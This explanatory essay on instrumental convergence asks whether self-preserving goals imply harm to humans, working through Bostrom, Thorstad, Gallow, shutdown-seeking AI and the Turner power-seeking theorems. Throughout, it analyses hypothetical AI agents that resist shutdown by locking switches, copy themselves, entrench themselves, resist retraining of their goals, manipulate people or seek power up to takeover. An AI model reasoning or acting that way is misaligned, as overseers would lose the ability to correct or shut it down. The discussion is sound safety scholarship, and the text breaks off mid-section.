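# Instrumental convergence: do most self-preserving goals imply harm to humans?

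## What does it mean to say that most goals would harm humans?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that intelligent agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in two 2008 papers, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known formulation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to argue that a very capable machine could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a dangerous purpose. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, as saying that most goals, on reflection, "could make use of resources currently being used by humans".

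That argument tends to conflate two claims. The first is that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to keep itself running. The second is that almost any such goal would lead the agent to harm humans. The second doesn't follow from the first, because an agent can have excellent reasons to stay in operation and no reason to hurt anyone, as most people do every day.

### Goals, means and intelligence

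A goal here means something an agent values for its own sake, which Bostrom calls a "final goal" and others call a "terminal goal". An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin gives the example of someone who has an instrumental reason to open an umbrella because they want to stay dry. They would not have that reason if the umbrella were full of holes or if they would rather get wet.

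The usual model of goal-directed choice is expected-utility maximisation. A utility function assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. For each available act, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act, adds up the products, and chooses the act with the highest total. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), defines the expected utility of an act A in this way:

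EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

The sum runs over all possible worlds W. D(W) measures how well W satisfies the agent's desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of W supposing the agent does A.

The formula doesn't restrict what the agent may want, and it doesn't require the agent to have only one goal. A function that puts weight on paperclips, on honesty and on not injuring anybody is still a single utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios describe an agent with one overriding goal, while humans have no single utility function and language models give answers that imply different values under different prompts. Weighting partly answers this objection because it can represent a mixture of concerns, but it cannot represent an agent whose preferences shift with every prompt. How closely real systems fit the model remains an open question.

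Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A very intelligent machine could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi. He allows for a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not how probable each one is, and Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any particular alternative.

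Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence offers a way to predict some of what an unknown agent would do, even if intelligence leaves its goals this open. He writes that attaining several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. If an agent's goal concerns the future, then in many scenarios it can make success more likely by still being around to act. This gives it a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own existence.

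Bostrom makes his claim about "a wide range" of goals, not all goals. As Sharadin points out, a critic therefore cannot refute him with a single goal that lacks the usual instrumental reasons. An agent that wants only to be switched off, for example, is consistent with Bostrom's claim.

### Which goals count as self-preserving or harmful

The set of all goals under consideration is the goal space. Four kinds of goal within it matter here:

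- A self-preserving goal is one whose best pursuit, in a given situation, includes keeping the agent in operation.
- A harmful goal is one whose best pursuit, in a given situation, seriously harms humans, for whatever reason.
- A hostile goal is a harmful goal that values harm to humans for its own sake.
- A human-compatible goal is one whose best pursuit, in a given situation, does not seriously harm humans.

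In a given situation, every goal is either harmful or human-compatible, and either kind may be self-preserving. The argument depends little on hostile goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most prominent proponents of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, write in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to their 2025 book, that "the issue is not malice, but indifference". An agent that wants paperclips and is indifferent to people can still have a harmful goal.

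Because these definitions include the phrase "in a given situation", the same goal can call for self-preservation in one situation and not in another. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the milk. Now suppose the agent is a machine that a passer-by might switch off on the way. It can prevent this by stopping to lock its switch, but then the milk will be late. Let the utilities, which are invented for this example, be 10 if the milk arrives promptly, 6 if it arrives late and 0 if it never arrives. If the chance of interference is 10 per cent, going straight to the shop has an expected utility of 9 and locking the switch has 6, so the machine does better to take no precautions. If the chance is 50 per cent, going straight has an expected utility of only 5, so the machine does better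 to lock the switch.

The same goal can be human-compatible for one machine and harmful for another, depending on their abilities. If the goal is to deliver milk quickly, the fastest route along an empty road hurts nobody. When a crowd blocks the road, a machine the size of a picnic cooler has to go round it, but a ten-tonne lorry can deliver sooner by driving through, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

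Bostrom describes the same dependence on a larger scale. His pi-calculating agent may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more digits, but it would try to destroy them once it expected that to yield more. He also notes that an agent that can't easily acquire resources may find that doing so isn't worth the effort. The claim that most goals are harmful is therefore always about agents with certain powers in certain positions. People who make it usually have in mind a superintelligence, an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's, with a real prospect of overcoming resistance, which is a substantial assumption. Gallow says he knows a natural way to assign probabilities to possible desires, but not to the decisions an agent might face.

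### Three grades of harm

The mildest of these harms is loss of resources, when an agent's projects take land, energy or materials that people were using. The effects can range from a higher electricity bill, which is not a serious harm, to hunger. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls the severe version "incapacitation", in which AI systems undermine people's power to get food and shelter, form social connections and build meaningful lives.

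*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes its definition of loss of control from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bales separates two forms of lost power that fit here: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also counts something close to incapacitation as loss of control. People could in principle lose control and remain well fed. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cautions that the consequences need not be catastrophic, and compares computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because a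 virus does not plan around the people trying to remove it, as an AI system might. Whether a comfortable loss of control counts as harm is partly a value judgement, and Bales mostly sets that question aside.

Extinction needs more argument than either of the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that human populations are dispersed and live in different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Bostrom's explanation in *Superintelligence* (2014) is that human bodies consist of useful matter and that people depend on many more resources nearby. For this to lead to extinction, it would have to hold everywhere on Earth, and the agent would have to want even the last of those resources enough to take them. Extinction is one kind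 of harm, so the share of goals that lead to it cannot be larger than the share that are harmful, and may be a good deal smaller.

### The claim as a share

With these definitions the central question becomes a question about a conditional share. Of the self-preserving goals, what fraction is harmful? Let S be the set of self-preserving goals and H the set of harmful ones, for the same kind of agent in the same situation. Then:

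share = size of (S and H together) ÷ size of S

The goal space may be infinite, so "size" requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of goals. The choice of measure is contentious, but a finite case is enough to show the logic.

Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 goals are self-preserving, and that 99 per cent of the harmful goals are self-preserving. Proponents of the worry typically make both claims, and both are true in each column below.

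| | Few harmful goals | Many harmful goals |
|---|---|---|
| All goals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Self-preserving | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful | 100 | 800 |
| Self-preserving and harmful | 99 | 792 |
| Share of self-preserving goals that are harmful | 11% | 88% |

Most goals could favour survival without most of those goals being harmful to humans. It is also plausible that most harmful goals favour survival, because an agent planning something people would try to stop would benefit from surviving the attempt. But this would be just as plausible if harmful goals were rare, so we can't infer from it what fraction of the goals that favour survival are harmful.

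In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection to arguments from shutdown avoidance. He argues that it is useful to know that an agent determined to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, because this answers the reply that people could simply switch it off. But it does not show that agents are likely to be determined to disempower humanity. Seeking power, in the sense of being well placed to achieve one's goals, is equally compatible with wanting to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

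### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad also separates three claims of increasing strength that often share the name "instrumental convergence".

Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, including power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to seek them to such a degree that succeeding would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

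The step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit fails for many ordinary agents. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Some reply that a superintelligence would find resources easy to acquire. Bostrom, for example, argues that once self-reproducing space probes exist, a single launch could gather resources across much of the observable universe. Gallow responds that a drawback is whatever the agent does not want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small already assumes something about the agent's desires. Better technology saves time and energy, but it doesn't make injuring people any less undesirable to an agent that cares about them.

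Thorstad uses himself as an example that bears on the step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek control over the whole world, and he thinks this is not only because they would be unlikely to get it, but also because most would not want it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise the same possibility for nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor and may attach at least modest value to the welfare of foreigners. These cases show that an agent can want power without wanting ruinous amounts of it. They are weaker evidence about AI, because people and states already have the concern for others that pessimists expect an AI to lack.

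Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is close to the claim that the conditional share is high where the harm is loss of control. They differ because Thorstad's claim is about what intelligent agents are likely to do, while the share is about a set of goals. If developers reliably gave agents goals from a small, harmless part of the goal space, the share could be 88 per cent and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would still be false of the agents that exist.

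Yudkowsky and Soares claim that dangerous strategies are useful for "the vast majority of possible terminal goals" and that the likely outcomes are reliably bad for humans. Bostrom was more guarded in 2012, when he warned that one cannot "blithely assume" a superintelligence calculating pi would leave human interests alone, but by 2014 he was calling existential catastrophe the default outcome. Gallow judges the convergence thesis "mostly false" for agents whose desires are drawn at random, but grants that it contains some grains of truth. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which leaves open whether the claim is true.

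## Which goals give an agent a reason to keep itself running?

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that unless designers take special precautions, even a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for other people's safety. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that an advanced system will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though most have good reason to do it.

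A goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running if the agent can't pursue that goal while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues roughly that if your goal is to play good chess, you should try to stay on, because you play no chess while you are off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the same argument in terms of expected utility. A future in which someone has unplugged the robot contains no chess wins, so it has very low utility, and a robot that maximises expected utility will therefore try to prevent the unplugging. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to stay alive even though nobody gave it a fear of death.

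### What the argument assumes

Bostrom's version is more careful than the slogans, since he claims an instrumental concern for survival only "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions". A little algebra shows what those conditions are. Let V_on be the agent's expected utility if it keeps running, and V_off its expected utility if someone stops it, both scored by its own goal. Suppose that some precaution, such as locking its switch, lowers the chance of a stoppage by d and costs the agent c. The precaution is worth taking when

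d × (V_on − V_off) > c

If the robot has already delivered the coffee, it gains nothing by staying on, so V_on equals V_off. The same is true if the coffee machine is broken and nothing the robot does will make a difference. If a colleague is ready to fetch the coffee instead, the gap between the two values is small. The precaution also has to use few resources compared with the benefit it brings.

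An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 if it arrives and the robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time when nobody stops it, so V_on is 9.5. Locking the switch cuts the chance of a stoppage by 20 percentage points but loses 1 in value because the coffee gets cold. If nobody else will fetch the coffee, V_off is 0 and locking the switch gains 0.2 × 9.5 = 1.9, which exceeds the loss, so the robot should lock it. If a colleague would step in and succeed 90 per cent of the time, V_off is 9 and the gain is only 0.1, so the robot should fetch the coffee without locking the switch.

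### Goals that come to an end

A goal that an agent will soon complete gives it little reason to keep running afterwards, if it can be sure it has succeeded. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that they meet the specifications. An expected-utility maximiser would keep checking as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

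An agent that has almost certainly reached its goal may keep working to remove the remaining doubt. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this "entrenchment" and trace it to three assumptions: the agent maximises expected utility, it never completely rules out any possibility, and it gains utility only from reaching its goal. Their example is an agent that needs 1,000 paperclips, has made a million, and is 99.999 per cent confident of success. It still has a tiny reason to hedge. If success gives it 10 units of utility, removing the remaining doubt adds at most 0.0001, and an agent that cared even slightly about saving electricity would probably have stopped long before. Goldstein and Robinson add that a deadline may help, because the agent can do nothing more towards its goal once the date has passed, although an agent that is unsure of the date might carry on.

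Designers could also write a stopping condition into the goal. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that convergence arguments treat AI too much like a living organism, and that a properly designed system would have conditional goals under outside control. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee only while its owner wants some has nothing left to do when the owner changes his mind.

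This is a fair point about what is possible, but such a design may be hard to get right. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that meet a few harmless-looking conditions. The theorems suggest that such agents will often interfere with their own shutdown button, either to stop people from pressing it or to get them to press it, even when this sets back their other goals. Part of the difficulty is that neutrality about shutdown is easily upset. Under the theorems' conditions, if an agent has no preference between stopping early and running longer, any improvement to either option makes it prefer that option.

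### Successors, copies and sacrifices

An agent has less reason to protect itself when something else will pursue its goal just as well. This is common for software, because a program can copy itself exactly. Bostrom suggests that the survival of a particular implementation need not matter much to such agents. A chess program with a thousand identical copies loses almost nothing when somebody deletes one of them. If its developers plan to replace it with a stronger player that has the same goal, V_off is higher than V_on, and the program has a reason to welcome the change.

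An agent that does little to protect the machine it runs on may still be hard to switch off. It may neglect that machine because it has spread to others, as Omohundro's chess robot does by breaking into other computers. Whether its goal is self-preserving then depends on whether "the agent" means one copy or all of them.

An agent can achieve some goals only by destroying itself. A guided missile with the goal of hitting its target has a reason to avoid interception on the way, but no reason to preserve itself at the end of the flight, because surviving would mean missing the target.

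### Goals of shutting down

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. For such an agent V_off is higher than V_on, so it has a reason to shut down rather than keep itself running. An agent that could reach its own off-switch would just press it, which is safe but useless. They would put a barrier in the way and remove it once the agent had done some work for people. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock. While the agent can't hack, it has to earn access to the safe by completing tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and turns itself off rather than using the skill against humans, so the goal also works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Because the agent is off once it succeeds, it also can't entrench itself out of doubt that it has succeeded.

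Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an agent whose goal is to be switched off would manipulate people into doing it, for example by causing trouble. Goldstein and Robinson imagine a system meant to produce cute pictures of animals that produces disturbing ones instead, so that its users will switch it off. They reply that this is a safe way to fail, since the system ends up off and its designers can try again. Next time, the designers could respond to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which cuts the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed up the process. Doing the work would then be the better way for the agent to reach its goal. They argue that, to make the objection decisive, a critic would have to show that nobody can design an environment in which obeying is the agent's better way to get switched off.

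Their reply works well for disturbing pictures. For serious damage, it depends on people keeping control of the agent's computing power and not panicking. Frightened owners might shut the agent down at once, and an agent that expected this would have a reason to make the damage serious. It would then have a harmful goal that is not self-preserving, a combination the usual argument treats as rare.

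The exact wording of the goal matters too. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an agent seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off. A shutdown-seeking agent that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none of them kept running.

### Preserving the agent and preserving its goal

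Goldstein and Robinson also concede that a shutdown-seeking AI might resist people who tried to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. An agent can therefore protect its goal without any interest in protecting itself. Omohundro already treated these as separate drives in 2008, one to keep the utility function from being modified and another to keep the system from harm. A machine can also survive while losing its goal, as when engineers retrain a chess robot to play draughts. Judged by the robot's old goal, retraining it is about as bad as unplugging it.

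Bostrom thinks that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, since an agent is more likely to pursue its present goal in the future if it still has that goal. He allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might change its goal because others have preferences about what it wants, or because it already has the goal of becoming a more compassionate kind of agent. It might even delete part of its utility function because storing that part uses resources worth more than any benefit it is ever likely to bring.

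Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Proponents of instrumental convergence can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want their thesis to hold for agents with almost any ends. Ronya, for example, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She doesn't fail to pursue her goal on Monday, because nobody has offered her cake, or on Tuesday, because she no longer has the goal. They argue that she is therefore never instrumentally irrational, since she never fails to take the means to a goal she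 has at the time.

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Southan agrees that preserving a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational, but denies that abandoning the goal is irrational. The paper does not predict that AI systems would abandon their goals.

The best reply in that discussion uses a different example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it. At that moment she still wants a blue wall and can see that there won't be one if she loses the goal. Means-rationality requires her to take the necessary means to her goal, and keeping the goal is one of them, so she is already making a mistake on the first day, even though the effect on the wall comes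 later.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that an agent would normally be irrational to get rid of means it will need later, as Marian would be if she threw away her paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will then never fail at a goal it still has.

That exception is hard to defend. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, it makes no difference to the wall whether she loses her paint or her goal. The exception would make more sense if she wanted the wall to be blue only while she cared about it, but that is a different goal. The reasoning also seems to excuse too much. A chess robot without power has no goals to fail at, so the same reasoning would excuse a robot that let someone unplug it for good when it could have prevented this without giving anything up. That robot has plainly made a bad choice by the standard of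 winning chess games.

One could also question the assumption that irrationality must occur at a particular moment. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. Marian's two days could be such a period, though Andreou was not writing about the timing problem.

Utility functions make the disagreement easier to see. One participant in the LessWrong discussion contrasts two sorts of agent. Writing s_t for the state of the world at time t, they maximise, respectively,

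E[Σ V_0(s_t)] and E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

An agent can score each future moment by the utility function it has now, V_0, or by the one it will have at that moment, V_t. Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips a day for ten days, but can change its goal to making cakes after the first day. If it judges the future by its present goal, it keeps that goal, because doing so produces 100 paperclips instead of 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, its best plan is to rewrite itself to want something very easy to achieve.

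The standard model of an expected-utility maximiser is a V_0 agent, and Gallow finds that even randomly selected desires give such an agent some bias towards keeping them. So the timing problem leaves goal preservation intact within the standard model. It does show that the model assumes an agent judges its own future in a particular way, and Southan is right that means-rationality alone may not require this. The person who drew the contrast expects AI developers to build V_0 agents anyway, partly because humans are roughly like that, and Southan finds this plausible as a separate argument.

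### What it is to promote a goal

Sharadin raises a different objection, that the convergence thesis relies on an unexplained idea of "promoting" a goal. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument about resources from two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. The second is that acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goals a superintelligent agent might have. It follows that almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them. The same argument works for self-preservation if we replace acquiring resources with staying in operation.

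Sharadin accepts that the argument is valid and assumes the premise that links reasons to promotion, but he disputes the claim that the dangerous act promotes almost any goal. On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely, so whether it does depends on what we compare the act with. The coffee robot may be more likely to succeed if it locks its switch than if it stands idle, but less likely than if it goes straight to the coffee machine. Other philosophers explain promotion in terms of how an act fits with a goal. Sharadin argues that neither kind of account supports the claim, and that accepting either weakens the case for alarm.

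We can avoid the word "promote" by comparing the expected utilities of particular acts, as in the coffee example. But each comparison covers only one goal in one situation, so anyone who claims that survival serves almost every goal still has to show that the comparisons usually favor survival. An agent can also have some reason to protect itself but a stronger reason to hurry, as in the milk errand.

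### Open-ended goals and short tasks

How often a goal favours survival depends heavily on how much of the future it covers. Suppose an agent gains one unit of utility for every day on which it makes coffee, and values each day at a fraction δ of the day before. If someone stops it tonight, it loses δ/(1 − δ) units, which is 9 units when δ is 0.9 and 99 units when δ is 0.99. The more patient agent would therefore sacrifice up to eleven times as much utility to prevent a shutdown that was otherwise certain. *The Shutdown Problem* reaches the more general result that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence its shutdown button.

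A robot that wants only one cup of coffee by nine o'clock has nothing but that cup to lose by being shut down. It may have a reason to protect itself at half past eight, if people keep interrupting it, but by ten it has none. An agent that wants to win as many chess games as possible, or to calculate digits of pi indefinitely, has a goal with no end point. Open-ended goals like these are therefore nearly all self-preserving for an agent that can make progress on them, has no equally good replacement, and can protect itself with little sacrifice. A much smaller share of short, completable tasks is self-preserving. The overall proportion of self-preserving goals depends on how common each kind is among all possible goals, and the stock examples are a poor guide to that because writers chose most of them for being endless.

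## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about most goals?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues prove results about every goal that a simple kind of model can express. Examples such as chess robots and coffee robots can't show what most goals favour, because the writers who chose them could have chosen others. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on the paper's model.

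### The model and the definition of POWER

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices over time. It has a finite list of states that the world can be in, a finite list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and the agent's action. A policy assigns an action to every state. A reward function, which replaces the utility function from the earlier examples, assigns a number to every state.

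An agent that passes through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on collects a total of

R(s_0) + γR(s_1) + γ²R(s_2) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and works like δ in the coffee example, so an agent with a higher γ is more patient. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with two choices. It can shut down, which puts it in a state it can never leave, or it can enter a room, where it arrives at a desk. It can then stay at the desk or move freely between the desk, a window and a bench, but it can't return to the junction.

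Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define a quantity called POWER, in capitals, for each state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the largest expected total the agent can collect from s when its reward function is R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

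If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, because the robot has to accept that state's reward, which averages 1/2. From the desk, the robot can choose the best of three places, and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the desk has more POWER. The definition doesn't refer to other people, so a robot alone on an empty planet could have plenty of POWER.

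Which state has more POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If we are certain that only being shut down is rewarded, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1 and the desk has a POWER of 0. A claim about most goals therefore needs a way to compare goals that doesn't rely on choosing a convenient distribution.

### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues consider all the permutations of a reward function, which reassign the same rewards among the states. They say that most reward functions favour entering the room if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour entering the room as favour shutting down. They compare this to a vote in which each permutation has one ballot. Because the definition allows ties, "most" is a little weaker here than in ordinary English.

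Suppose the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. We can assign them to shutdown, the desk, the window and the bench in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. A very patient robot goes wherever the 4 is, because it can stay there indefinitely. If the 4 is on shutdown, we can arrange the other three rewards in 6 ways. So the robot chooses shutdown in 6 of the 24 assignments and stays in the room in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same split.

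Fewer permutations favour the room when the robot is less patient. If γ is close to 0, the robot looks only one step ahead and compares shutdown with the desk, and each has the higher reward in 12 of the 24 permutations. As γ increases, the window and the bench matter more, and the number of permutations that favour the room rises from 12 to 18.

The count includes agents that want to be shut down, such as those Goldstein and Robinson propose to build. Such an agent might get a reward of 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else. This reward function has only four distinct permutations, three of which favour the room. The theorem allows for this agent and doesn't make it any harder to build.

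With n places in the room, a patient robot prefers the room in n out of every n + 1 permutations, so 99 places would give 99 per cent. The figure depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Counting the two ends of the bench as separate places raises the room's share from three quarters to four fifths, although nothing in the room has changed.

Eighteen permutations out of 24 amount to a 75 per cent chance only if all 24 are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they weight every permutation equally, and that in practice people may be more likely to specify some than others. Gallow and the philosopher Christian Tarsney instead start by assigning probabilities to goals.

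### The two main results

One of the main results is about keeping options open, and it holds at every discount rate. Suppose that the futures available to an agent after one action contain a copy of those available after another, meaning that the smaller set would fit inside the larger if we swapped the labels of some states. Suppose also that no third action would lead to any of the same states. Then most reward functions favour the action with more futures. That action also tends to lead to more POWER, as long as the agent can't return to its starting point after taking the other action.

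The proof pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with its own partner that favours entering the room. If the robot does better to shut down, shutdown must carry a higher reward than the desk, since otherwise the robot could do at least as well by entering the room and staying at the desk. Swapping those two rewards gives the partner. The robot can now collect the higher reward by staying at the desk, so it does better to enter. Reward functions that favour shutdown therefore can never outnumber those that favour the room.

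The futures have to match exactly at every step, a condition that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy. If the robot had to cross a corridor where it couldn't stop before reaching the desk, the room would no longer contain a copy of the future in which the robot goes straight to one state and stays there.

Their other main result avoids this problem by considering only agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case where γ is 1. A corridor makes no difference to such an agent, because its average reward depends only on the long-run pattern of states it settles into, such as sitting on the bench for ever. Suppose that one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and that no pattern outside the two sets that could be uniquely best shares any states with them. Most reward functions then favour ending up in the larger set.

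If an agent could stay for ever in one state but could also settle in at least two others, most reward functions therefore favour settling in one of the others. The agent can still pass through most such states on its way, as the robot might pause at the bench before it settles at the window. But it can't leave shutdown, so an agent that would do better to settle elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether.

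Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. In one position, going left kills the player, while other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

The better action sometimes leads to less POWER. In another of their examples, one route leads to three places where the agent could settle, and a shorter route leads to only two of them. With random rewards, the longer route has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But the shorter route is the better choice two times out of three, because the longer one is better only when the place it alone reaches has the highest reward.

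### Agents that are not optimal

Both results assume that the agent has found an optimal policy and can see the complete state of the world, and trained AI systems rarely meet either condition. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* showed that the counting argument needs only a decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function or the reward function used in training.

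They call a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some permutation of the parameter makes B more likely than A whenever the original parameter made A more likely than B. For any starting parameter, at least as many permutations then favour B as favour A. If n permutations each do this and never produce the same parameter twice, at least n times as many permutations favour B as favour A. In the robot's case n is 3, because we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for the desk, the window or the bench, and the 18 permutations that favour B are three times the 6 that favour A.

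A procedure that picks the outcome with the highest utility is retargetable in this way, and so is a simple learning algorithm that tries each action and then repeats the one that gave the highest reward. A procedure that always shuts down, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli also include a procedure that ignores its parameter and chooses an outcome at random. A robot that picked at random among the four places would end up in the room three times out of four without wanting anything. The result therefore depends largely on the number of outcomes on each side and little on reasoning about survival.

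They also apply the idea to trained agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose engineers reward an agent for the items it holds at the end. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, can't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of item rewards will make it leave. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms could end the game with a sword. If it stays in the first room because the reward for a key is higher than the reward for a sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave.

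Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve. If so, once these methods are good enough, most settings of the reward function would produce agents that seek power in the real world. They list several cases where their results don't apply or aren't a cause for concern, including an AI that shares human interests and one whose decisions aren't retargetable.

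### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This goes well beyond what he and his colleagues had proved. In their original paper, they only conjectured that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they said they did not yet understand formally when, or even whether, agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

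Thorstad's first objection, which he calls "premise shifting", returns to his point that a reason to avoid shutdown isn't yet a reason to disempower humanity. In the robot example, suppose someone is sitting on the bench and the robot can settle there only by injuring them. Of the 24 permutations, 18 are self-preserving, and 6 of those 18 are harmful, or one third. If the room is empty, the share is zero, and if someone is in each of the three places, it is 100 per cent. In all three cases, the theorem gives the same result: 18 permutations are self-preserving and 6 are not.

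Thorstad considers whether agents might need to take over to keep their options open, either because more resources allow more options or because people could use resources to close options off. He replies, following Gallow, that disempowering humanity might itself close options off by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And as with money, an agent could value open options without going to catastrophic lengths to keep them.

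A defender of Turner's prediction could apply the theorem directly to a choice between leaving people in control and disempowering them. People in control can switch an agent off and prevent many other outcomes it might want. If the futures open to the agent after a takeover contained a copy of the futures open to it under human control, and the other conditions held, most reward functions would favour the takeover.

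That argument is coherent, but someone would have to show that its conditions are true. A takeover closes off every future in which people still run their own affairs, and nobody has proved that the futures it opens up include a match for each of those. The attempt might also fail and leave the agent worse off. The case for a takeover therefore depends on the agent's abilities and on what people would otherwise stop it from doing, and the theorem covers neither.

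### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection, "threat durability", is that a serious threat shouldn't have an easy fix. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and all it does there is something like counting sheep.

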